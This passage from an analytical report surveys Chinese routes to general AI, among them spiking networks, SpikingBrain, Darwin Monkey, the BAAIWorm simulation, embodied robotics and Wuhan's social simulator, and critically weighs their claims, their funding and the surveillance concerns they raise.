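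Even this neuron is a crude copy of a real one. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations of 1952 describe ion flow through a neuron's membrane in much more detail, but they are far too slow to solve for a large model. The wiring differs too. In a standard artificial network, nearly all of a neuron's input comes from the previous layer. Hannas and colleagues quote an estimate that only 5% to 10% of a brain neuron's input does, with the rest coming from neighbours and later stages of processing.

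### Two ways to train one

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is a learning rule from biology. If the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, it may have helped to cause the spike, and the synapse gets stronger. If it fires just after, the synapse gets weaker. The usual formula for the change in weight is

Δ*w* = ±*A* exp(−Δ*t*/*τ*)

where Δ*t* is the gap between the two spikes, and the sign is plus if the sender fired first. With *A* = 0.1 and *τ* = 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds changes the weight by about 0.06, and a gap of 60 milliseconds by only 0.005. Poo helped to establish the rule. In 1998 he and Guo-qiang Bi measured this curve in rat neurons growing in a dish.

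STDP takes little computation because each synapse uses only the spike times of the two neurons it connects. But it strengthens connections between neurons that tend to fire together, whether or not that is useful. Researchers therefore often add a reward signal. Each synapse keeps a fading record of the change STDP would make, and changes strength only if a reward follows.

Surrogate-gradient training instead starts from backpropagation, in which a program calculates how the output would change if a weight were slightly larger. This fails if, for example, the neuron with an input of 0.09 should have fired. Raising the input to 0.091 lifts the final potential from 0.9 to 0.91, and the neuron still doesn't fire. The calculated effect is zero, so the program doesn't change the weight and the neuron never learns.

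The solution is to keep the all-or-nothing spike when the network runs but treat the output as rising smoothly around the threshold in the backward calculation. The program might assign a slope of 1 when *V* is between 0.5 and 1.5, and zero elsewhere. At 0.9 the slope is now 1, so the program increases the weight, and the neuron starts to fire once the input passes 0.1. These surrogate gradients generally give much better results than STDP on hard tasks, but they require the calculation that Xu and Poo hoped to replace.

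### Learning without forgetting

A network that learns to recognise the digits 0 to 4 and then trains only on 5 to 9 may almost completely lose its ability to recognise the first five, because the new training overwrites weights it used for them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. LLM developers manage it by mixing old material into new training, or by leaving the parameters unchanged and putting new information in the prompt.

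A local learning rule could confine the damage to part of the network. *Controlled Forgetting* (Allred and Roy, 2020), from Purdue University in the United States, describes a spiking network that does this with STDP. When an input is new, a signal modelled on dopamine speeds up learning in a few targeted neurons, while the others retain what they have already learned.

Zhang Tielin, Xu, Poo and colleagues published a related algorithm, neuromodulation-assisted credit assignment, in *Science Advances* in 2023. It uses signals about the expected answer to set the level of a simulated neuromodulator at selected synapses, and that level determines how much each synapse strengthens or weakens. The network then changes fewer weights for each new task. In five continual-learning tests, it forgot much less while using little computation. These tests were classification problems, far smaller than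 the tasks LLMs handle.

The algorithm worked in ordinary networks as well as spiking ones, so the benefit came from the neuromodulation, not the spikes. Other brain mechanisms also work without spikes. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) copies the way the brain reactivates patterns of activity that represent old memories. An ordinary network generates imitations of its past activity and rehearses them while it learns something new.

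A more recent method copies child development. *Let AI grow like the brain*, from Science China Press, describes a network that learns a series of cognitive functions. It grows long-range connections through an evolutionary search while suppressing and pruning local ones. All of this supports Xu and Poo's view that neuroscience is a good source of ideas about memory, but it gives less support to the view that AGI will need spiking networks.

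### BrainCog and the minds of others

People who call a system brain-inspired may mean that it saves energy, that it resembles a biological brain, or that it can do the wide range of things a brain can do. Success at one of these is poor evidence for the others.

Zeng's main project, BrainCog, aims both to resemble the brain and to cover a wide range of cognitive functions. The open software platform provides spiking neurons, learning rules and models of brain areas that other researchers can combine. *BrainCog* (2022), which later appeared in the journal *Patterns*, lists five groups of functions: perception and learning, decision making, knowledge and reasoning, motor control, and social cognition. The platform also simulates animal brains, including a whole mouse brain with simplified neurons. The project's website, *Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Engine for Brain Simulation and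 Brain-inspired Artificial Intelligence*, gives the long-term goal as artificial brains for "conscious living machines".

One application is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks*, built a network with parts modelled on several brain areas and trained it with reward-modulated STDP. In a simple grid world, one agent may head for danger because it has a false belief about its surroundings. A second agent, watching, has to use its own experience to recognise the mistake and decide whether to step in. In 2023 Zeng's group published a sequel in *Patterns*, in which agents predict one another's behaviour in cooperative and competitive games.

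Zhang Tielin and Xu took a different approach to the same problem. *Mixture of personality improved spiking actor network for efficient multi-agent cooperation* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2023), which Xu coauthored, describes a spiking network that estimates a partner's personality before choosing an action, so that it can cooperate with partners it has not encountered before.

These experiments address social intelligence, which Zhu calls the final barrier to AGI, and they follow biology more closely than most AI research does. But inferring what one agent can see on a small grid is much simpler than following a family argument, and a platform that offers five groups of functions isn't yet a single system that has them all. In 2023 Zeng's team proposed evolving the circuits of spiking networks, so that a search process rather than a designer would find wiring that works. The Chinese Academy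 of Sciences' *Chinese Scientists Propose Strategy for Studying Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence* (2023) quotes Zeng presenting this as an idea for research on general intelligence, not as an example of general intelligence.

### SpikingBrain

CASIA's SpikingBrain models can hold a conversation, write code and do mathematics, which makes them by far the most capable spiking systems covered here. Most of these abilities came from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary open LLM from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, altered its design and trained it further on about 150 billion tokens. The team points out that this is less than 2% of the data needed to train a model from scratch, but Qwen2.5 had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens.

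The conversion changes how the model handles long texts. In a standard transformer, every token attends to all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the attention computation. Half of SpikingBrain-7B's layers attend only to the most recent 4,000 or so tokens. The other half use linear attention, which compresses the text so far into a fixed-size memory. Pan and colleagues compare this to human memory, though linear attention is also common in LLMs that aren't described as brain-inspired.

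To convert its internal values into spikes, the model first divides each value by a threshold, which adjusts to the average size of the values, and rounds the result to a whole number. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a value of 2.6 becomes 5. In binary, 5 is 101, which the system can send as a spike, a pause and another spike. The receiver weights the spikes by position to recover the 5, then multiplies it by 0.5 to get 2.5.

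This is a clever way to compress numbers, but it differs greatly from the neuron described above. Pan and colleagues removed the leak because it made training unstable. Without it, an input of 0.09 would trigger a spike at the twelfth step instead of never triggering one. The model learns by backpropagation, with a shortcut for the rounding that resembles a surrogate gradient. The team ran the main tests of its ability with ordinary floating-point numbers, without spikes. When they switched the spikes on, the 7B model's average score on seven tests fell only slightly, from 70.0 to 68.8.

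A successor, *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), came out in April 2026. It converted the newer Qwen3-4B with only 14 billion tokens of continued training, followed by training in following instructions and reasoning. The next table compares the SpikingBrain models with ordinary Qwen models.

| Test | SpikingBrain | Ordinary Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), 7B model, 2025 | 65.8 | 74.2 |
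| General knowledge (MMLU), 76B model, 2025 | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| Average of eight tests, 5B model, 2026 | 66.3 | 69.6 |
| Retrieval from long texts (RULER), 5B model, 2026 | 50.9 | 62.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024), 5B model, 2026 | 33.3 | 76.7 |

The team made the 76B model from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen by copying parts of most layers many times and letting the copies specialise. It uses about 12 billion parameters for each token but scored slightly below the smaller model it came from. The 2026 model lost little on general tests but more than half its score on competition mathematics. Pan and colleagues blame a shortage of hard problems in the training data. They may be partly right, because further training with a Qwen model as teacher raised the score to 46.7.

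The speed gains depend on the length of the text. In 2025 the team measured a 26.5-fold reduction in the wait for the first word of an answer to a million-token prompt, and estimated a reduction of more than a hundredfold at 4 million tokens. In 2026 they measured a tenfold gain at 4 million tokens with the new model. At 128,000 tokens, the new model takes longer than Qwen to produce each word after the first, but it still finishes a short answer sooner. All these gains come from the changes to attention. One of the 2026 model's mechanisms, which picks out relevant blocks of earlier text, comes from Moonshot, a company that builds ordinary LLMs.

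The claimed energy savings depend on hardware that isn't yet widely available. For the 2025 model, the team counted an average of 1.13 spikes per value and multiplied that by the energy of a small addition. This gave a saving of 97.7% compared with standard 16-bit arithmetic and 85% compared with 8-bit arithmetic. They say these figures assume idealised hardware. In 2026 they designed and simulated a circuit that used 46.5% less power than an 8-bit design at the same clock speed. But power is energy per second, and the spiking circuit handles the bits of each number one after another. If that makes it slower, the energy saving per answer will be smaller than 46.5%.

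The models don't solve the problem of forgetting either. Pan and colleagues started from a version of Qwen that followed instructions well, but it became much worse at this during the conversion, and they had to train the skill again. SpikingBrain does show that engineers can turn an existing LLM into one that handles very long texts efficiently, at modest cost. The 2025 models also showed that China can train such systems without Nvidia chips, which matters because of export controls but has little to do with the brain. They ran for more than two weeks without interruption on hundreds of chips from the Chinese company MetaX, at nearly the same efficiency as on Nvidia's A800.

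### Tianjic, Darwin Monkey and counting neurons

Tsinghua University's Tianjic chip made the cover of *Nature* in 2019, and the paper's title presented it as a step towards AGI. Shi Luping's team designed the chip to run spiking and ordinary neural networks side by side, which normally need different hardware. Its 156 cores contain about 40,000 neurons and 10 million synapses in total. The team demonstrated it on a riderless bicycle that balanced, followed a person, avoided obstacles and obeyed spoken commands. An ordinary image-recognition network found the person, and a spiking network recognised the commands.

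The bicycle showed that one small, low-power chip could run several kinds of network together in real time. People had chosen the tasks and trained a network for each, so the bicycle didn't show general intelligence. A conventional computer could have run the same networks, though less efficiently.

Darwin Monkey, also known as Wukong, is much bigger. Zhejiang University unveiled it in August 2025 as the first brain-inspired computer with more than 2 billion neurons on dedicated chips. It contains 960 Darwin 3 chips, each with over 2.35 million neurons, according to TechBriefly's *Zhejiang engineers build brain like computer with 960 chips* (2025). Lifeboat Foundation's *Chinese researchers unveil world’s largest-scale brain-like computer Darwin Monkey* puts its typical power use at about 2,000 watts. Its makers say it has carried out logical reasoning, mathematics and content generation.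 Chinese press accounts at the time reported that it did this by running a version of a DeepSeek model, so these abilities, like SpikingBrain's, came from an existing LLM.

One objection is that neuron count is a poor measure of intelligence. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. Darwin Monkey's comparison with a macaque is also generous. A macaque has around 6 billion neurons, usually with thousands of synapses each, while the machine's 100 billion synapses average only about 50 per neuron. GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, has more parameters than the machine has synapses, but that did not make it comparable to a monkey's brain. Per neuron, the machine also uses about 4,000 times as much power as a human brain.

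Xu and Poo would probably accept most of this, since they credit the brain's efficiency to its types of neuron and pattern of connections, not the number of neurons. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* reports that the machine's makers want it to be both a simulation tool for neuroscientists and a stepping stone to AGI. Size does help with the first purpose, because simulating a large brain takes a lot of neurons, but researchers also need to know how to connect them.

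### A worm in a computer

Biologists know the connections between neurons best in *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. It was the first animal whose nervous system was fully mapped, and for decades it was the only one. Yet the map alone isn't enough to predict what the worm will do, because it leaves out how strong each connection is and how each neuron responds.

BAAI researchers, including Huang Tiejun, tried to fill these gaps with BAAIWorm, published in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024. They modelled 136 of the worm's neurons involved in sensing and movement, gave each a realistic shape and electrical properties, and adjusted the connections until the simulated activity resembled recordings from live worms. They then linked this brain to a soft body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. What the worm senses changes its brain activity, which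 moves the body and changes what it senses next. The simulated worm swims towards food in a zigzag, as real ones do. The researchers could also remove parts of neurons or connections and see how the movement changed.

BAAIWorm is arguably the most biologically faithful of these systems. It is not presented as efficient, since simulating detailed neurons takes a lot of computation, and it can only find food. It also shows how far off the strong form of brain emulation is. Scientists have had a complete wiring diagram of the worm's 302-neuron nervous system for nearly 40 years, and they are still working out how less than half of those neurons produce one kind of behaviour.

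### The China Brain Project

Much of the money for this kind of research comes from the state. In 2012 the Chinese Academy of Sciences began a ten-year project to map the functional connections of the brain, with a budget of 600 million yuan ($84 million), and in 2015 it added brain-inspired AI to the project. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute, an American centre for brain research, told Hannas and colleagues in 2020 that the project had so far produced few new scientific insights.

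The national China Brain Project is larger. Poo, Xu and others outlined it in 2016, a few years after the United States and the European Union had started their own large brain projects, and it formally began in 2021. Chinese planners describe its structure as "one body, two wings". The body is basic research on how the brain produces cognition. One wing is the diagnosis and treatment of brain disease, and the other is brain-inspired AI, including brain-computer interfaces. Press reports put the budget for the first five years at 5 billion yuan, or roughly $750 million. AI is only one wing, so its share must be much smaller. Medicine and basic science would justify much of the spending even if the work never led to AGI.

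The founders did have AGI in mind, however. Hannas and colleagues quote the 2016 outline as calling for a general AI "capable of multitasking, learning, and self-adapting". The plan was to get there by mapping the brain at an intermediate scale, fine enough to show how different types of neuron connect across regions but coarser than a diagram of every synapse. China's large supply of laboratory monkeys gives it an advantage in this work.

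The authors expected such maps, together with records of the circuits' activity, within about 20 years. If they were right, engineers who want to copy the brain's wiring won't have a full plan until the mid-2030s. In 2019 Poo compared the state of brain science to that of physics at the beginning of the twentieth century. That same year, Huang and two coauthors predicted that within 20 years spiking machines with a structure close to the brain's would far outperform the brain. Seven years later Huang was telling interviewers that the transformer was the path that works.

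## The case for learning in the world: robots and Wuhan's social simulator

BAAI's simulated worm finds food only because its makers gave it muscles, a fluid to swim in and something to sense. Several of China's best-known AI scientists think general intelligence has similar requirements, and that a machine should learn by acting in an environment and observing the results.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University was one of the first scientists in China to study AI, beginning in 1978. At 89 he was still arguing for embodied AI, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *AI's Next Leap* (2024). *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, summarises a newspaper essay by Zhang, who also co-wrote the Tsinghua article on third-generation AI. In the essay, he credits LLMs with the ability to understand and produce language, a crucial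 foundation for AGI. But people also learn through contact with the physical world, so he expects only embodied machines to reproduce the full range of human abilities.

Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University made a similar argument in 2023. They contrasted "Internet AI", which learns from a fixed set of data, with AI that learns by interacting, and called the lack of physical interaction a bottleneck on the path to AGI. Wang also founded the robot company Galbot, so he has a commercial interest in embodied AI. In their report on the subject, Hannas and colleagues quote both men and Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who calls embodied intelligence "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence".

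### Does intelligence need a body?

The argument combines several claims, some much better supported than others. The oldest is that words have to be grounded in experience. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more Chinese. Max Riesenhuber, a Georgetown neuroscientist, told Hannas and colleagues that LLMs have this problem because they must infer what a word means from its relations to other words, which leaves them prone to misinterpretation.

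People blind from birth know that bananas are yellow and that orange is closer to red than to blue. They learned this from what other people say, so relations between words can carry a lot of information about things a person has never sensed. Many current models also learn from images and video. Grounding probably matters most for knowledge that people rarely put into words, such as how hard to grip an egg. Grounding is therefore important for robots, but less obviously so for mathematics or law.

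A second claim is that feedback from the world corrects errors. Suppose a household job has ten steps, and a robot gets each one right 95% of the time. If it can't notice its mistakes, it finishes the job correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If it notices every failure and can retry each step once, the success rate rises to about 98%. Hannas and colleagues include a reduction in hallucinations among the theoretical advantages of embodied AI. Software can also provide feedback. An LLM can run a program it has written and see whether it crashes, and proof-checking software will reject a false step in a proof. A robot that uses an LLM as its planner can still invent things that its sensors don't check.

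Embodied machines could also pool what they learn, since a company can send an update to every robot it has sold, whereas a person can't copy a skill into anyone else's head. If all 12,800 humanoids that China produced in 2025 worked 2,000 hours a year, they would record about 26 million hours of experience. But many of those hours would show similar boxes being moved to similar shelves. Robots also differ in their joints, hands and software. Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026) say in *Embodied AI*, a report for the Berlin think tank MERICS, that the lack of standards makes datasets difficult to share.

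Evolution offers some support for starting with the body. A 2023 paper by a group that included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, quoted by Hannas and colleagues, argued that most of the work of building general AI lies in matching the perception and movement of animals, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be considerably smaller. Animals took hundreds of millions of years to evolve good senses and limbs, while human language came very late. But engineers may not find the same things hard, since they built machines that could play chess and write essays before they built any that could clear a table.

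A body is not sufficient for general intelligence. Cats have agile bodies but lack human-level intelligence, and industrial robots have worked in factories for decades without becoming more general. Hannas and colleagues concede that embodiment "per se will not lead automatically to AGI" and that much of the Chinese research may simply produce more useful robots. It is harder to settle whether a body is necessary. People with severe paralysis from birth can be highly intelligent, which suggests that a person doesn't need to handle objects to learn to think. But they still have senses, other people around them, and a brain that evolved to control a body.

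Some Chinese philosophers doubt that embodiment and generality are compatible. In *The Grail Quest*, Xue and Liu describe an "embodied-general paradox" and want researchers to give up the illusion of AGI and aim instead for machines that act on their own using a local model of their surroundings. A dolphin illustrates the tension, because its body and senses suit it only to the sea.

### How a robot turns a sentence into a movement

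A vision-language-action model, or VLA, uses an LLM to control a robot. Suppose someone tells the robot to put a cup in the sink. Its cameras photograph the room several times a second while sensors measure the angles of its joints. A vision network divides each picture into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers. The LLM receives these lists and the words of the instruction as one sequence and processes them in much the same way. It then produces a movement instead of a word.

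Google DeepMind's RT-2, which introduced the idea in 2023, turned movements into tokens by dividing the range of each kind of movement into 256 intervals. If the robot's hand can move up to 10 centimetres left or right in one step, each interval is about 0.08 centimetres wide, and a move of 3 centimetres to the right falls into the 167th. The model predicts the token for that interval as it would predict the next word, then does the same for the other directions, the rotation of the hand and the grip. Many newer models generate a short stretch of smooth movement at once, because predicting movements token by token is slow.

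A separate controller drives the motors, often hundreds of times a second. For each joint it applies a turning force of roughly

*τ* = *a*(*q*\* − *q*) − *bv*

where *q* is the joint's present angle, *q*\* the target angle and *v* its speed, while *a* and *b* are constants that engineers tune. The first part pulls the joint towards the target, and the second slows it down so that it doesn't overshoot. Then the cameras take another picture and the cycle starts again. Chinese plans often call the part that decides what to do the robot's "brain" and the part that coordinates its movements the "cerebellum".

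A survey by Xu Jun and colleagues at Xi'an Jiaotong University distinguishes end-to-end models like the one above from layered systems, in which one model plans and others carry out the steps. It adds a third route, world models, which predict what will happen next from the current state of the surroundings and a possible action. A robot could use one to compare several ways of picking up the cup before it moves. Chang and colleagues call the concept broad and ill-defined, but SenseTime, Huawei and the carmaker XPeng are working on it. BAAI followed with a world model called Physis in June 2026.

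Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer note that embodied systems typically rely on an LLM for language and reasoning, so embodied AI isn't really an alternative to LLMs. Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's president, told *China Electronics News* (2025) that embodied intelligence means AI, and large models especially, entering the physical world. Mu-ming Poo, the neuroscientist who wants engineers to learn from the brain, also says an LLM can serve as a robot's brain. RT-2 showed why developers like this arrangement. In situations unlike those in its robot training, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for a predecessor that hadn't learned from text and pictures on the web.

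The training is also less embodied than the theory calls for. Usually a person operates a robot by remote control, and the model learns from recordings to predict the operator's next movement. Its parameters then stay fixed, as an LLM's do, until the developers train it again. Some teams also have the robot learn by trial and error, but Zheng and colleagues' objection to models trained on fixed datasets applies to many robots too. According to Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, nobody in China or the West has built a fully autonomous system that keeps updating its own model of the world.

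### From simulation to the factory floor

LLM developers could start with the text of the internet, but nobody had been recording what physical tasks, such as plugging in a cable, feel like. Hao, Tang and Zheng (2026), in *具身智能的关键挑战和技术* ("Key challenges and technologies of embodied intelligence"), put the difficulty of collecting good data first among the field's obstacles. The Shanghai company AgiBot has a facility where people control more than 100 robots, almost entirely to collect data. Chinese factories could supply much more data, though Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer report that developers often struggle to get access to it.

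Training robots in simulation is cheaper than training them in the real world. Thousands of virtual robots can practise at once, faster than real time, and nobody has to reset them after a fall. But a simulator never matches reality exactly. If a robot learns to push a cup across a virtual table with a friction coefficient of 0.5, it may push too hard on a real table where the coefficient is 0.3 and send the cup over the edge. Engineers therefore vary the simulation, for example by choosing a new coefficient between 0.2 and 0.8 for each attempt. The robot then has to learn a way of pushing that works across the whole range, which engineers hope includes the real table's friction.

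Training in simulation works better for some skills than for others. Walking and kicking depend mainly on the robot's own limbs, whose weights and motors its makers know well. Plugging in a cable depends on how soft materials bend and how tiny surfaces touch, which is much harder to simulate. Unitree trains its robots in simulation with software from the American chip company Nvidia. This difference may explain why its robots can perform impressive acrobatics while Chinese humanoids in general still struggle with cables and small parts. Chang and colleagues add that most robots in promotional videos follow a program or a human operator rather than acting on their own. Hannas and colleagues say it is difficult to establish how well Chinese robots' skills transfer from simulation to the real world.

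RoboChallenge tests models on real robots, with 30 tasks such as stacking bowls and watering a plant. GigaBrain-0.1, from the company GigaAI and a robotics centre in Wuhan's province, Hubei, ranked second in the world in February 2026. China Optics Valley's *OVC's 'Robot Brain' ranks second globally on RoboChallenge platform* (2026) reports that robots running the model performed tasks like putting a pen in a box "flawlessly". China's best models are clearly competitive on these tasks, but the leading scores were lower than that word suggests. A month earlier, another Chinese company, Spirit AI, had taken first place with a model that succeeded in about 50% of its attempts, compared with about 43% for π0.5, a model that the American company Physical Intelligence had released for anyone to use.

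Factories are a harder test. In March 2025 a team of humanoid robots from the Shenzhen company UBTech was using a reasoning model based on DeepSeek's R1 to lift boxes, assemble parts and check quality at a plant of the electric-car maker Zeekr. UBTech's founder has said humanoids in Chinese factories are still only half as efficient as people. Chang and colleagues describe most current uses as small trials with limited tasks.

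They also cite an estimate by Guotai Securities that a humanoid would be worth buying at 160,000 yuan, or two years' pay for a worker earning 80,000 yuan a year. The average price is 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. UBTech's newer Walker S2 can change its own batteries, so it might work three shifts a day. At half a person's speed, it would then replace one and a half workers. Even on that generous assumption, it would save 240,000 yuan in two years, before any repairs, which is less than the average humanoid costs.

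### Robots for growth or for AGI

China's leaders have put embodied AI into their national plans anyway. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer identify five things it could do for them: speed up economic growth, replace workers in an ageing population, strengthen the military, make other countries depend on Chinese robots, and lead to AGI. The first four would be good reasons to build robots even if AGI were impossible. For the fifth, they cite scientists like Zhang and a 2024 report by a research body under the industry ministry. Chang and colleagues put "possibly" before AGI in their list of the benefits policymakers see.

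Hannas and colleagues think the choice between practical robots and AGI is a false one. They believe that influential Chinese scientists and policymakers see the two goals as compatible, and that profits from one could pay for the other. They point out that a Chinese guide to grading embodied intelligence, issued in October 2024, makes AGI the fifth and final stage.

The two goals are compatible, but funding seems to favour the industrial one. Local governments pay up to 30% of the cost of some automation projects and give discounts to buyers of humanoids, and the national plan is to double the density of robots in manufacturing by 2030. When embodied AI first appeared in the government's annual work report, *Pioneering the Future of Embodied AI* (Yu, 2025), an article in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, presented it as a leap forward for manufacturing. A government interested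 mainly in AGI would have less reason to subsidise purchases, whereas putting AGI at the top of a grading scale takes very little money.

The motive affects what researchers are likely to learn. A factory needs a robot that does a few jobs reliably, and may have no use for one that explores. Industrial demand could still help AGI research by making robots cheaper and generating data from many different workplaces. China's manufacturing base is large enough for this, but it will help only if someone combines those separate jobs into one general system.

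### What Wuhan has built

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a CSET report, describes Wuhan as the test bed for a different way of reaching AGI, which is to put AI into the city's factories, services and social life so that it can learn from them. The report's evidence comes from two projects in the East Lake High-tech Development Zone, also known as Optics Valley.

In May 2021 CASIA, Huawei and the zone announced the first, a planned Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform for what Hannas and colleagues translate as "autonomously controllable AGI". The original phrase, 自主可控, is standard policy language for technology that China can make and control without foreign suppliers, so it probably refers to the supply chain and not to a machine's autonomy. An AI computing centre opened the same month with 100 petaflops of capacity (one petaflop is a thousand trillion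 calculations a second) and had 400 by September 2024. In December 2021 CASIA launched an institute nearby, Wuhan AI Research.

The computing centre hosts Zidong Taichu, a large model for text, images and other data that CASIA, Huawei and the new institute developed together. This half of the project therefore looks a lot like the large-model approach it is supposed to be an alternative to. CASIA says it wants an "evolvable" system for open and complex environments, and Hannas and colleagues believe that exposure to the centre's roughly 300 client companies will help AI evolve. But they don't give an example of the model learning from a client, and providing a company with AI services doesn't by itself teach the AI anything.

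The second project began in November 2022, when Peking University led the creation of the PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its executive director is Wu Zhiqiang, formerly an electrical engineering professor at Wright State University in Ohio, and its chief scientist is Zhu Songchun. Its main product is a "large-scale social simulator". Wu said in June 2024 that the basic platform was complete. That October, the institute presented version 1.0 at a forum that brought the two projects together.

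### How the social simulator works

The simulator extends Zhu's framework of skills, values and cognitive architecture from one mind to a society. The September 2025 *Science* feature on BIGAI and its Wuhan partner describes three kinds of agent, each with its own skills and values: individuals such as citizens, organisations such as companies and schools, and society-level agents such as governments. They interact in a 3D copy of Optics Valley, which covers about 200 square miles, and families and businesses are supposed to form from their interactions. The model uses de-identified data about an area with 1.18 million people.

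The programmers can't ask all these people what they value. According to the project page *Large Social Simulator*, the system instead uses large-scale records of movement to learn what individuals and groups prefer, such as efficiency, safety or convenience. If a commuter always takes a 30-minute metro ride for 4 yuan when a taxi would take 20 minutes and cost 30 yuan, saving ten minutes is probably worth less than 26 yuan to her. From enough such choices, a program can estimate how she would react to a higher fare or a new road.

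Like the Tong Test, the method can lead its users to mistake one motive for another. The commuter may value her time highly but not have 30 yuan to spare. Planners who misread her motive could wrongly forecast what she will do when her income changes.

The published plans go well beyond what the developers say they have built:

| Part of the project | Reported as existing | Promised or hoped for |
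|---|---|---|
| CASIA's platform | A computing centre, a large model and about 300 client companies | A system that evolves towards AGI through use |
| Size of the simulation | Communities and one urban district | Nations and whole civilisations |
| Use in government | Version 1.0, launched in October 2024 | Early warnings, policy forecasts and management of megacities |
| Use in research | A platform for Zhu's team and its partners | Access for researchers around the world |

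Most of the middle column comes from the developers or from local officials and newspapers. The accounts in *Science* and from CSET don't report any test of the simulator's forecasts against what the residents of Optics Valley later did. The team could run a fairly simple test by publishing a prediction about traffic before a new metro line opened, then comparing it with the passenger numbers.

The simulator, as described so far, also doesn't learn by acting in the real world, as the argument for embodiment requires. Hannas and colleagues write that AI in the simulator is meant to optimise human behaviour and learn from it, in a self-improving cycle. That would require the system, or officials following its advice, to change something in the real city and feed the results back. So far, the developers describe a model that learns from records of what people did. The simulated citizens act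 and get feedback, but only from a world their designers made. The simulator is larger than Tongtong's apartment, but otherwise adds little evidence about AGI.

### Whether Wuhan is a national pilot

Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the project across China if it succeeds. New policies in China often start with a local trial. Wuhan hosted one in 1987, when it opened the first of what became a national network of centres for high-tech start-ups. Wuhan AI Research's description of itself as "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country" is weak evidence of a plan to expand, because Chinese institutions use this formula so often.

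The other evidence is mixed. Hannas and colleagues take a 2025 funding guide from China's National Natural Science Foundation as confirmation of state support for the simulator, but the passage they quote calls for realistic simulations with many agents and doesn't mention Wuhan. They also treat AgentSociety, a simulator from Tsinghua University, as a continuation of the same project. Tsinghua researchers did collaborate on the Wuhan simulator, but *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that run on LLMs, whereas Wu says his system differs fundamentally from LLMs.

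Judging by later news, Wuhan looks more like a city using AI for many ordinary purposes than one running a single programme to raise an AGI. Peking University's *Professor Wang Dong's Research Team Conducts Survey in Wuhan* (2025) reports that a team from the university visited in September 2025 to work out an "Optics Valley Model" of AI governance, so at least some academics think other places could learn from the city. That November, Wuhan AI Research began work on a river simulator to help with water security and climate adaptation, according to Wuhan University's *WHU and Wuhan AI Research launch AI-enhanced watershed simulator studio* (2025). China Optics Valley's *Wuhan aims to become leading city in digital intelligent economy* (2026) describes an action plan for 2026–28 with an economic aim in its title.

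### Simulation and social control

CSET worries most about how the state might use the simulator. Hannas and colleagues see Wuhan moving from support for industry to "a design for total management", and connect the simulator with the "city brains" that Chinese cities use to process data from cameras and sensors. They find it hard to imagine an outcome consistent with Western freedom of choice and expression, because the developers want to give AI values that suit the Communist Party.

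Zhu had rejected the comparison before CSET published its report. In a message on the institute's website, he says that the simulator is a general-purpose intelligent agent on the scale of a society, not a city brain or a digital twin of a city. That description doesn't rule out using the simulator for surveillance, and a general agent with a model of everyone in a city could be more useful for surveillance than a traffic system.

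The developers' own descriptions give CSET some grounds for concern. Zhu told the state-run Global Times that future uses would include managing megacities and monitoring population flow, and he has described the platform as a tool for "social governance through early warning and analysis". Some of this is ordinary city planning, since every large city needs to know how crowds move in order to do things like add trains before a festival, but officials can also use the same forecasts to send police before a protest.

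Other parts of CSET's case are weaker. Hannas and colleagues take AgentSociety's study of how inflammatory messages spread as a hint of where the Wuhan project may be headed. But Piao and colleagues also use AgentSociety to simulate a universal basic income and the effects of a hurricane, and social scientists in democracies study inflammatory messages too. The CSET report also doesn't document a case in which officials used the simulator to control anyone.

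The developers' main safeguard is that the data are de-identified. This protects people less than it may seem, because patterns of movement are distinctive. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of them. Whoever supplied the Wuhan data may also still have the originals, with the names attached.

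## The case for large models, and how their Chinese critics' predictions have fared

Zhu, Zeng Yi and the advocates of embodied AI all start from something LLMs supposedly can't do, and want to build it in. People who build LLMs answer that the models have already learned many things nobody designed into them. They expect further training, on more data and harder tasks, to supply most of what is missing.

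### What scale and reinforcement add

The effect of scale is unusually regular. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and found that one formula fitted them well:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/*D*⁰·²⁸

*L* is the average penalty when predicting the next token (the −log *p* of LLM training), *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. No model can remove the 1.69, because a writer could often have chosen a different word. The other two terms shrink smoothly as the model and its data grow. So before a company pays for a large model, it can train some far cheaper small ones and use them to forecast how well the large one will predict text.

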